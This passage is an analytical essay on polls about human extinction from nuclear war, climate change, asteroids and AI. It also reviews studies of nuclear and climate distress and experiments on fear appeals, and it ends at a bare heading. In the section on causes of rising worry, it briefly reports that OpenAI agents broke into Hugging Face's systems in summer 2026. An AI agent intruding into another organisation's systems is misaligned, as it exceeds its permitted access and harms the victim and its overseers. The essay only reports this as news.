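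It is also weak evidence against Pinker's idea that people have a limited supply of anxiety. The share of people picking nuclear war rose 18 points and no other hazard's share fell, though respondents could pick at most three. But anyone who had picked only one or two causes in January could add nuclear war without dropping another.

In the American survey of 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to pick nuclear war (56% and 55%) but differed on most other hazards. Democrats were more likely to pick climate change (56% to 12%), and Republicans were more likely to pick a religious apocalypse (19% to 5%). Republicans were also slightly more likely to pick AI (18% to 12%). That doesn't show they were more worried about it, because respondents could pick only three hazards, and a Democrat who chose nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic couldn't also choose AI.

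### Asteroids, and the hazard that pollsters leave out

Ord thinks AI is a far greater danger this century than asteroids are, but in 2025 more Americans picked an asteroid than AI. They weren't necessarily disagreeing with him, since YouGov set no time limit and over a hundred million years an asteroid is a sensible choice. But if people took their fears straight from the experts who warn about extinction, AI should have come well ahead. Adults under 30 were the exception, with 21% picking AI and 13% an asteroid. (They are too young to have seen *Deep Impact* or *Armageddon* in the cinema, which may or may not have something to do with it.)

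In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids that might hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA. Half said the same about monitoring the climate, and about one in ten about sending astronauts to the Moon or to Mars. These answers are judgements about what a space agency should do, and people can want asteroids monitored without being afraid of them.

Pollsters hardly ever ask about supervolcanoes. The closest option on YouGov's lists is "an extreme seismic event (volcano / tsunami)", which 15% of Americans picked in 2025 and 23% of British adults picked in January 2022 (YouGov, 2022). A tsunami could not kill everyone, and people who picked this option may have been thinking of one like the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami rather than an eruption at Yellowstone. So there is no good figure for how many people worry about a supereruption, even though Ord considers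 one a greater danger than an asteroid.

### The same question about AI, from 2023 to 2026

On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. More than a thousand technology leaders had recently called for a pause in AI development, and YouGov had quoted their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" in the previous question. Critics reasonably suspected that this had pushed the answers up. The nine-hazard survey a week later was partly a reply to them. YouGov moved the pause question after the one about AI, and asked only people who hadn't called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. The total who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46%.

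The statement on extinction from AI came out that May, but later polls found lower figures. YouGov (2023) found 43% in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly the same wording and found 36%. Differences between the samples could explain some of the drop, but there is no sign of a lasting rise.

In March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though this was a slightly different question. The main change appears only when the answers are split by politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

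Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) describes a similar split on a milder question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 46% in 2023 to 56% in June 2026 among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. The national figure was 52% in both years, so it does not show these opposite shifts.

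### What a rise on one side implies

If expert warnings frightened everyone who heard them, concern should have risen among conservatives too in the later period, as it did among Republicans earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous and the first big warnings about AI appeared, Pew's figure rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats.

The obvious explanation is that people judge a warning partly by who endorses it and who dismisses it. On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump called the risk of extinction from AI a hoax, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. Conservatives who trust him have a reason to discount what the laboratories say, while liberals who distrust him and associate AI with his allies in the industry might become more suspicious of the technology without reading any scientist's work.

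Democrats have also soured on AI in ways unrelated to extinction. The share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed, from 70% to 68%. Warnings that AI might escape human control give people little reason to expect unemployment. A general dislike of AI was probably growing on the left, and it probably contributed to the rise in concern about extinction.

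The split isn't a natural result of left-wing politics either. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. It found that left-wing hostility to AI was an Anglo-American phenomenon. That hostility is also recent. An American study by Clearer Thinking from October 2025 found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. This fits Pew's 2025 figures, which had the parties nearly level at 50% and 51% as they swapped positions.

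The warnings may still have affected conservatives. Their overall level of worry could have stayed flat because the laboratories frightened some of them while the president calmed others. The group of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed since 2023. But the figures do rule out the idea that expert warnings simply make the whole public more afraid.

### Three true headlines from September 2026

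Senior figures in the AI industry issued new warnings in September 2026, and two polls soon followed. Politico commissioned Public First, a London research firm, to question 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of respondents were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

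An editor could have chosen any of these:

| Possible headline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 73% are concerned about AI's threat to human survival | Quinnipiac, very or somewhat concerned |
| 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Public First, top three answers |
| 37% see a significant risk or think it almost certain | Public First, top two answers |

All three headlines are accurate and describe the same public in the same month. Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5%. He could honestly tell Quinnipiac that he is somewhat concerned, since 5% is enough for something that "could potentially" happen. Public First didn't tell him what number "moderate" stands for, so he might call the same 5% a moderate risk, which puts him in the first two headlines but not the third. He might also call it very low, which puts him only in the first.

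Comparisons between polls from different years are the most misleading, because they can suggest a sharp change in fear that the polls don't establish. In August 2023 YouGov asked whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, and 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Comparing those figures with YouGov's 2026 figures for liberals and conservatives would suggest that fear had dropped sharply on both sides, while YouGov's 46% from April 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73% would suggest a sharp rise.

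Changing what counts as a yes can move a poll result by tens of points, but adding arguments to the question made little difference in a YouGov test in April 2023. YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, one with no arguments, one with technology leaders' fears, and one with both those fears and the critics' reply. Support was 57%, 61% and 60% respectively.

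Public First had asked Americans to judge a risk, but journalists then added emotions that nobody had measured. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described them as terrified, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described them as afraid. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same poll, described panic spreading around the world. Politico itself, as quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day". If anything, 63% understates the share who think so, because a person who calls the risk very low still thinks it could happen.

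*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 academic studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers often treat perception, attitude, opinion and trust as interchangeable. Hardly any of the studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, the kind of system that most extinction warnings are about.

### Who believes the warnings, and what they fear

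Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk, with Germany and Spain at the lower end. In France, 62% did, and only 6% ruled out any danger. Americans stood out mainly in how many thought destruction almost certain, at 17% compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

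That 17% is hard to take literally. Someone who thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone would presumably want its development stopped, plan differently for retirement and talk about it constantly. Some no doubt do. Others may have chosen the strongest answer to show that they hate AI. The question also gave no time limit, so "almost certain" could refer to something happening a thousand years from now.

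Politics mattered less in this poll than in YouGov's. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) shows that the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain, at 17%, and that most of the gap came from the "significant" answer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, in a survey a few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A question about "risks" in general also covers jobs, data centres and other issues on which the parties disagree.

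About half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make the products look powerful. The French answers were almost identical.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. Although the recent news had been about rogue agents, 52% chose human misuse and 33% chose AI agents. Many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been thinking of people misusing AI, not the AI takeover that safety researchers describe. This doesn't mean the public had ignored the experts, since Amodei had also warned about misuse in his January essay.

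A poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so. Roughly eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporter that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned human extinction, citing *The Terminator*.

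### Worry with and without a prompt

Theusch put jobs first because nobody had told him to start with extinction. In most of the polls above, pollsters did tell people to start there, so the results measure prompted worry, which is what people report once a pollster has raised the subject. Prompted worry differs from salience, which is how readily the subject comes to mind unprompted.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, partly measured salience by asking British adults to write down, without a list, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) estimates that 58% would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI. Nuclear war, which usually leads when YouGov supplies a list, came second. When YouGov's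 list included volcanoes and tsunamis as an item, 23% of the British public chose it, more than twice the share who named any natural disaster unprompted.

Even this question suggests extinction to respondents, who only have to name a cause. Gallup suggests no topic and asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In a typical month of 2023, no more than a few per cent named climate change or the environment, while the economy, immigration and the government each drew far more responses. In April of that year, however, 52% told YouGov they were concerned that climate change would end the human race.

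Both results can be true of the same woman, who worries about the climate when somebody mentions it and about her rent the rest of the time. But Gallup's question has the opposite bias, because it is about the country's problems today. Someone who thinks about an AI takeover every week might still say "inflation", since a threat to the whole species isn't really a problem facing the United States. Open questions of this kind probably understate private worry about extinction about as much as a list of hazards overstates it, though nobody has measured either error.

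Governments respond more to the problems voters bring up themselves than to the worries voters report when asked. Discussing a 2026 voter poll by the magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs said he worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a leading issue for the public. The British figures on nuclear war suggest he may be right.

### Why a rise after warnings doesn't show that they caused it

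Liberals became more worried about AI between 2023 and 2026, when scientists and company heads issued many warnings. In the same years, AI products spread into offices and schools, towns argued about data centres, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The break-in could have frightened people who never heard an expert's opinion of it.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans also predates the warnings of September 2026, so they can't have caused it. Democrats were already more worried in YouGov's March survey about technology ending humanity, by 46% to 37%, and in Pew's June survey about daily life. The warnings of January and February might have contributed to the gap.

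Neither Politico nor Quinnipiac reported earlier results for its September question about human survival, so their figures can't show whether worry rose. Quinnipiac did repeat one broader question. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If the warnings had badly shaken people, this figure might have risen more, although people can fear extinction and still find AI useful in daily life.

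People who use AI more, or say they know more about it, are more likely to worry about it, but their age may explain both the knowledge and the worry. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never did. In the late 2024 survey, concern was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood AI a great deal, compared with only 5% of those over 65. In 2023 the young were twice as likely as the old to be concerned about AI, and they were also more concerned about climate change, asteroids and aliens.

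Pollsters also distort the picture by asking about a danger when it is in the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in the same week as a series of warnings, and Public First was polling within days of them. Few clients pay for a poll on extinction when the subject is out of the news. As a result, many polls date from peaks in coverage and few from the months afterwards, when worry may have faded.

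## Studies of distress about nuclear war, climate change and AI

Worry becomes harmful distress roughly when a person can't control it and it starts to interfere with sleep, work or relationships. This can happen even when the danger is real. For example, two students might both tell a pollster that they are very worried about climate change, but one sleeps well and passes her exams, while the other lies awake until three, misses lectures and has stopped seeing his friends. Only the second student's distress would concern a doctor.

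A symptom scale is one way to identify people in distress. The DASS-21 asks people how far 21 statements apply to them, such as "I felt I was close to panic". It gives separate scores from 0 to 42 for depression, anxiety and stress, and a depression score of 14 or more counts as at least moderate. Because the scale doesn't mention climate change or nuclear war, it can't suggest these dangers to people, but it also can't show why they feel bad. Researchers can instead ask people whether feelings about a particular danger are disrupting their lives, but this relies on them to know the cause of problems such as poor sleep. Interviewers can find out when the trouble started and what else was going on, though usually with only a few dozen people. Researchers who question the same people again years later can check whether the fear came before the symptoms.

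### Schoolchildren and the bomb

Between 1978 and 1980 the American psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack gave questionnaires to about a thousand school students. They asked what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, and whether nuclear advances had affected the students' plans for marriage and children. Many of the answers were bleak. Critics reasonably objected that the questions were leading, because even a student who had never connected marriage with nuclear weapons could easily guess what answer the psychiatrists expected.

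Other surveys avoided some of this problem. In 1983 Finnish researchers asked 12- to 18-year-olds to name their fears for the future without suggesting any, and war came up most often. An annual survey of American high school seniors listed nuclear war beside problems such as crime and drug abuse. The share of boys who often worried about it roughly quadrupled between 1976 and 1982. Nuclear winter can't explain that rise, because Sagan didn't announce it until 1983. Worsening relations between the superpowers are a more likely cause, though doctors and peace campaigners were also warning about nuclear war in those years.

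It was less clear whether the worry did any harm. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) cites several studies in which adolescents who feared nuclear war were more distressed in general, and one article that argued such worry went with good mental health. The studies that found more distress all questioned people only once.

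### The Finnish follow-up

Poikolainen and colleagues surveyed 1,518 students at ten Finnish high schools in the six weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991. Among other things, they asked how often the students had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Just under half agreed to a follow-up, and in 1995, 92% of that group completed the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test for common mental disorders such as depression and anxiety. The team excluded those who had used mental health services by 1991, which left 626 people.

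| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Reached the cut-off for a likely disorder in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% |

After the team adjusted for trait anxiety (a general tendency to be anxious) and immature ways of coping, such as denial, the odds of a likely disorder were still about twice as high among students who had feared nuclear war every week as among those who never had. Poikolainen and colleagues call this a twofold risk, which overstates it a little, because odds compare the people who reached the cut-off with those who didn't. In the table, 42% is about 1.7 times 24%. Trait anxiety mattered more, with the most anxious students having about 4.5 times the odds of the least anxious.

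The paper's title says that fear of nuclear war increases the risk of disorders, but its conclusion is only that the fear might help to cause a disorder or might be an early sign that somebody is vulnerable to one. The study can't show which is true because the students didn't take the General Health Questionnaire in 1990. Leaving out those who had been to a mental health service doesn't remove the teenagers who were already unwell and had never told anyone. The cut-off was also fairly low, since 36% of the women and 22% of the men reached it.

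Researchers returned to the subject when Russia invaded Ukraine. In *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022) surveyed 3,091 adults in March 2022. Those who feared war more were more likely to have symptoms of depression, with an odds ratio of 1.22 for fear of nuclear war and 1.25 for fear of conventional war. If the thought of everyone dying were especially damaging, the nuclear figure should have been clearly higher, although many people probably feared both kinds of war.

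Some people responded to the fear by taking precautions. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War*, a survey of Czech university students that year, found that nearly a quarter had begun to prepare for a nuclear accident, for instance by looking for shelters or storing food.

### Ten thousand young people and one question

The best-known study of climate anxiety, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. It reported that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 56% thought humanity was doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives.

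That last figure comes from a single item that people could answer with yes, no or "prefer not to say", and it does not mean that nearly half of them were ill. The questionnaire that Hickman and colleagues published lists nine areas of life, including sleep, school, relationships and having fun, and trouble in any one was enough for a yes. A girl who found it hard to concentrate after watching a documentary would give the same answer as one who had dropped out of school. The researchers also didn't ask about any other worry. In the middle of a pandemic, many of these young people might have said the same about money, exams or COVID-19.

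The results by country are odd. In Nigeria, 66% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, but only 51% were very or extremely worried. In Portugal, only 37% reported harm, but 65% were that worried. Some respondents in poorer countries may have been reporting harm from floods and heat rather than from their feelings. Others may have tended to say yes to whatever the survey asked. In the Philippines, 90% said climate change made them afraid and 48% said it made them indifferent, so at least 38% said both.

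Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions can encourage people to agree, though they note that respondents agreed more often with negative statements than with positive ones. They also say they can't tell how severe the distress was or whether it affected anyone's mental health. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis. People didn't know the survey's subject when they agreed to take part, so the sample shouldn't contain too many who already cared about the climate.

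A smaller study used better measures. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, Gordon, Bower and colleagues (2026) asked 323 young Australians in 2020 how often climate change made them feel each of 12 emotions, which gave a total from 0 to 36. The participants also filled in the DASS-21, a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress, and the team repeated the survey a year later. Each extra point of climate distress was associated with 0.11 extra points of depression, so somebody at the top of the climate scale would score about four points higher for depression, out of 42, than somebody at the bottom. The result for stress was similar, but climate distress had no clear association with anxiety symptoms or poor sleep.

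Even four points may overstate the effect of climate distress, because the team may not have measured everything else that mattered. Gordon and colleagues say, for example, that they didn't measure exposure to the media. Their sample was also unusual, because the young people had just lived through Australia's worst wildfire season and the start of the pandemic, and 64% had at least mild symptoms of depression.

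Interviews also don't show how often climate distress brings people to a counsellor. *There's no helpline*, a study of mental health services for the young, quotes a counsellor who called the subject "an unknown land". Another counsellor said it wasn't coming up in sessions. Young people may not be seeking help for it, or they may see a counsellor about something else and never mention the climate.

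### Whether anxious people do more or less

Clara Kühner of Leipzig University led a meta-analysis that combined the results of 94 studies of 170,000 people in 27 countries, according to Giving Compass. Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety?* reports that people with more climate anxiety had lower wellbeing but did more about climate change, both as activists and by cutting their own emissions. This is evidence against the claim that anxiety replaces action. Almost three-quarters of the studies came from the richer countries of the Global North, according to Leipzig University's *Study* (2025), so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

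The meta-analysis also counted worry as climate anxiety. Someone who worries about the climate for five minutes a day and then cycles to work fits its result, but that example doesn't show how distress affects people who can't get out of bed. Studies across the field blur these terms. *Scoping review*, a 2026 survey of research on children and young adults, describes climate anxiety, worry, concern and distress as overlapping ideas that researchers often define inconsistently.

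*Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a British study from March 2026, distinguished concern from anxiety. People who were concerned about climate change were more likely to be anxious about it, and both concern and anxiety were associated with greener habits and more activism. Younger people were more anxious, but the link with action was similar at every age.

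The links between climate anxiety and behaviour are often weak. In *Climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behaviours*, a 2025 study, anxiety had a correlation of 0.20 with eating vegetarian meals, which corresponds to 4% of the variation between people. The correlation with sharing cars or using other transport was 0.28 for men and 0.19 for women. For saving energy at home, it was only 0.09 for men and close to zero for women. People who felt a strong bond with nature were both more anxious and greener in their habits, so some of them might have eaten vegetarian meals even if they had not been anxious. Activism may also make people anxious, because those who join climate groups hear more about climate change.

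Not every study finds even a weak positive link between climate anxiety and environmental action. *Decoding the Public’s Real-Time Emotional and Cognitive Responses to the Changing Climate* cites one in which people with more climate anxiety did less for the environment. That study attributed the result to a loss of efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that one can carry it out. This could matter a great deal among young people, since about 70% of Gordon and colleagues' sample did not believe their own actions were making a difference to climate change.

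Studies more consistently find lower wellbeing among anxious people, but this is partly because of how anxiety is measured. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) combined 25 studies that used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale and found a correlation of about −0.30 between climate anxiety and wellbeing. The scale includes questions about whether thinking about climate change makes it hard to sleep or concentrate, and anyone who sleeps badly for this reason will probably score worse on a test of wellbeing too.

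### Fear, dread and climate policy

Moderate fear may prompt people to act, while something stronger may stop them. In February 2026, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues at Anglia Ruskin University in Cambridge published a result that seems to fit this idea, in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*. They asked 418 British adults how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment, from 0 to 100. The participants had also rated nine climate policies, such as higher taxes on airlines, for a possible total of 900 points.

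Support for the policies was higher among people who felt more fear (a standardised coefficient of 0.20) and lower among those who felt more dread (−0.24). Ten extra points of fear went with about 11 extra points of support out of 900, and ten extra points of dread with about 14 fewer. The ten emotions and gender together accounted for only about 5% of the variance in support.

The researchers also offered to plant a tree for each page that participants completed in a deliberately tedious number-spotting task. Taken together, the emotions did not predict how many pages people completed. Dread was associated with less support for policies on a questionnaire, but the study provides no good evidence that it made people less willing to work for the environment.

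The study can't show that fear or dread changed anyone's mind, mainly because the questions about emotions came last. By then most participants had read one of 11 messages meant to encourage climate action, which could have changed both their feelings and their views. The policies might also have caused the dread, for example in a driver who had just read about higher fuel taxes. Everyone in the study had just answered questions about climate change, although Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026) quotes Gradidge as saying that it looked at everyday emotions, whether or not people were thinking about climate change.

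Fear and dread are also hard to separate. The analysis in effect compares people who feel equal dread but different amounts of fear, and when two emotions overlap this much, a few unusual respondents can push their results in opposite directions. Nobody told the participants what "dread" meant, so the idea that it is an overwhelming form of fear is the researchers' interpretation. With ten emotions and three outcomes, chance alone would produce one or two "significant" results. An experiment can test cause more directly by inducing an emotion in people chosen at random. *The Role of Fear Sadness and Anger in Shaping Support* (Günay, Melek and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 1,330 people in Britain.

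### "I often think about death"

The most alarming figures concern AI. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, questioned 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They reported that 96% feared death and 93% were anxious about meaninglessness in connection with AI, and warned of a "psychological pandemic".

All 13 statements in their questionnaire came from a general test of existential anxiety, which is unease about death, fate, guilt and the meaning of life. They include "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety" and "I often feel anxious because I feel condemned". The team adapted them to AI only by putting the phrase "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each one. It is hard to know what somebody means by agreeing with the statement about feeling condemned when it begins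 with that phrase.

Respondents may have ignored the phrase about AI that the team added to the original statements. Almost half said they weren't aware of recent AI such as ChatGPT, yet their average anxiety score was 8.62 out of 13, nearly the same as the 8.65 among those who had tried ChatGPT. If AI had caused the anxiety, people who didn't know about it should have been calmer. The team could have checked this by giving half the respondents the original statements, but every respondent saw the phrase, so there is no baseline.

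The scoring raised the figures further. Most of the fears had two statements each, and one anxious answer was evidently enough to count. For emptiness, 57% gave the anxious answer to one statement and 52% to the other, but the paper reports that 79% had the fear. Some answers also look like misunderstandings. For example, 82% said no to the statement "I know life has meaning". The survey was in English, and respondents had found it through social media.

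One result connects existential anxiety scores with AI. People who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them at work averaged 9.35, and the 26 who strongly disagreed averaged 5.85. But generally anxious people would probably score high on existential anxiety and also fear for their jobs.

Other research on "AI anxiety" often concerns more ordinary fears. A scale by the Taiwanese researchers Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang combines anxiety about learning to use AI, losing a job to it, its misuse or loss of control, and machines that look human. Someone terrified of learning to use AI could score fairly high without ever having thought about extinction. To measure distress about extinction, researchers would need to ask about it separately and use a symptom scale that doesn't mention AI. A team already following the same people through 2026 could compare their symptoms before and after the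 warnings of that September.

### What else could explain the distress

The danger itself could be frightening people, whatever scientists say about it. Hickman and colleagues found that worry tended to be higher in poorer countries that climate change was already affecting. Among the richer countries, worry was highest in Portugal, where wildfires had increased dramatically since 2017. However, Gordon and colleagues found no clear difference in climate distress between Australians in postcodes that had recently had an extreme weather event and those in other postcodes. A postcode is a crude measure of exposure, since a flood can ruin one street and miss the next. Personal experience and science may also combine to cause distress. A woman whose house floods can see the water, but she probably learned from scientists that climate change makes such floods more likely.

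These studies contain surprisingly little evidence that the news causes this distress. In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, the Czech students who followed the war more closely were only slightly more afraid of nuclear war, and it could be that fear led them to follow the war.

Prior anxiety has better support as an explanation. It was a stronger predictor than fear of nuclear war in the Finnish study, and *Anger as a Bridge*, published in August 2026, contains a similar result for climate change. There, a general tendency to be anxious predicted negative feelings with a coefficient of 0.32, while the two parts of climate anxiety had coefficients of 0.11 and 0.14. Prior anxiety helps to explain why some students are more distressed than others. It can't easily explain why worry about nuclear war quadrupled among American boys in six years, unless boys had become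 much more anxious in general.

Hickman and colleagues emphasise distrust of governments. The University of Bath's *Government inaction on climate change linked to psychological distress in young people* goes further, saying that inaction is psychologically damaging. Young people who worried more about the climate felt more betrayed by governments, with a correlation of 0.43. But the betrayal scale partly measured how afraid and anguished people felt about governments' response to climate change, so some correlation with worry was almost guaranteed.

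The answers about daily life fit the theory badly. People who reported harm to their daily lives felt slightly more betrayed than others, but also slightly more reassured by what governments were doing. Young people in India and the Philippines were the most likely to report harm, at 74% in each country, and also felt the most reassured. Distrust might still add to distress within each country, but the published correlations combine all ten countries, so they can't show whether it does.

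## Experiments on whether frightening messages work

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students one of three lectures on tooth decay. The mildest mentioned cavities, and the most frightening warned that infections from bad teeth could lead to paralysis and blindness. Students who heard the most frightening lecture were the most worried straight afterwards, but a week later they reported the smallest change in how they looked after their teeth.

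A message can therefore raise felt anxiety without changing what people do. Many experiments measure neither anxiety nor action that takes time, money or effort, such as writing a letter that somebody will actually send. They record only stated support, which is what people tell a researcher they believe, favour or intend. These experiments can still show what a message caused, unlike Gradidge and colleagues' correlational study of fear and dread.

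### The extended parallel process model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why the same frightening message can move one person to act and put another off. According to the model, people first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

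People who judge efficacy to be high try to control the danger, for example by booking a vaccination. People who judge it to be low try to control their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, telling themselves that the risk is exaggerated, or deciding that whoever issued the warning is trying to manipulate them. For them, a more frightening message should make things worse, because it adds to their fear without giving them anything useful to do.

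Suppose astronomers announce that a large asteroid has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the Earth in twenty years. They explain that a spacecraft could push it off course, as DART did with a smaller one, and ask people to write to their representatives in support of the mission. The threat is severe and fairly likely, but the method has worked before and almost anyone can write a letter. The model predicts that frightened people will tend to support the mission.

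Now suppose volcanologists announce that a supervolcano has the same chance of erupting in the same period. Nobody can prevent the eruption, and the announcement doesn't recommend anything. The model predicts that frightened people will change the channel, or decide that the volcanologists just want more money. Changing the channel may be quite sensible in this case, since worrying about an eruption does nothing to stop it. (If the volcanologists had advised people to store food, some of the audience would have had a danger they could partly control.)

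The model can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. When a campaign fails, its designers can always say that efficacy must have been too low, so a fair test has to vary or measure efficacy. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (Hominski and Lin, 2026) cites a critique by Lucy Popova, who found no unequivocal support for the model's full set of 12 propositions.

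Some recent tests have found no effect. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, studied 230 people in Mexico and Chile who had at least one unhealthy habit. Each took one of three versions of a Red Cross course on preventing diseases such as cancer and diabetes. One version described only the dangers. The other two added practical advice, such as how to do squats, either before or after the dangers. Under the model, the advice should have made people keener to change, but all three groups reported similar intentions to do so. With fewer than 80 people per group on average, however, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

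Hominski and Lin gave 440 American students facts about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some students also read about the threat, and others read about the threat and then about reasons for hope. Among the unvaccinated students, neither addition changed how many intended to get vaccinated. But the groups didn't differ in their emotional responses, so the experiment barely tested the effect of fear.

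### What health campaigns have found

The largest review is much more favourable to fear appeals. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a less frightening message or none at all. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a random person from the fear-appeal group would have a more favourable score than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. If fear appeals made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

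PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* reports that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people only have to do once. Getting a test, for example, is easier than sticking to a diet. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, says of fear appeals that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

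The average of 0.29 combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, including both stated support and action that requires sacrifice. Only 9% of the articles were unpublished, and researchers whose campaigns failed may have been less likely to publish. An average across many samples also doesn't rule out a backfire among particular people.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a much stricter conclusion in 2013. They accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did, and found six. In those six, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. They concluded that health campaigns should be wary of threats, because the people such campaigns most want to reach, such as heavy smokers, often doubt that they can change.

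Both reviews found that efficacy matters. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, the average effect was 0.43 when the message also told people what they could do about the danger and 0.21 when it didn't. The reviews differ on whether fear does anything by itself. Many of the studies in the larger review measured only attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Peters, Ruiter and Kok's rule is therefore safer for somebody designing a campaign, but their six experiments are too few to show that threats never work without high efficacy.

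Research on vaccines since then has had mixed results. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies, 38 of which measured whether people intended to get vaccinated. Fear appeals significantly raised intentions in 18 of the 38. They may also have worked in some of the other 20, because a small study can miss a real effect. But a few studies found that fear backfired. In one, Chinese adults who saw frightening posters about COVID-19 were less willing to be vaccinated than those who saw posters that weren't frightening. One or two such results could be due to chance, but they make Albarracín's statement look too confident.

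### Dangers that one person can't prevent

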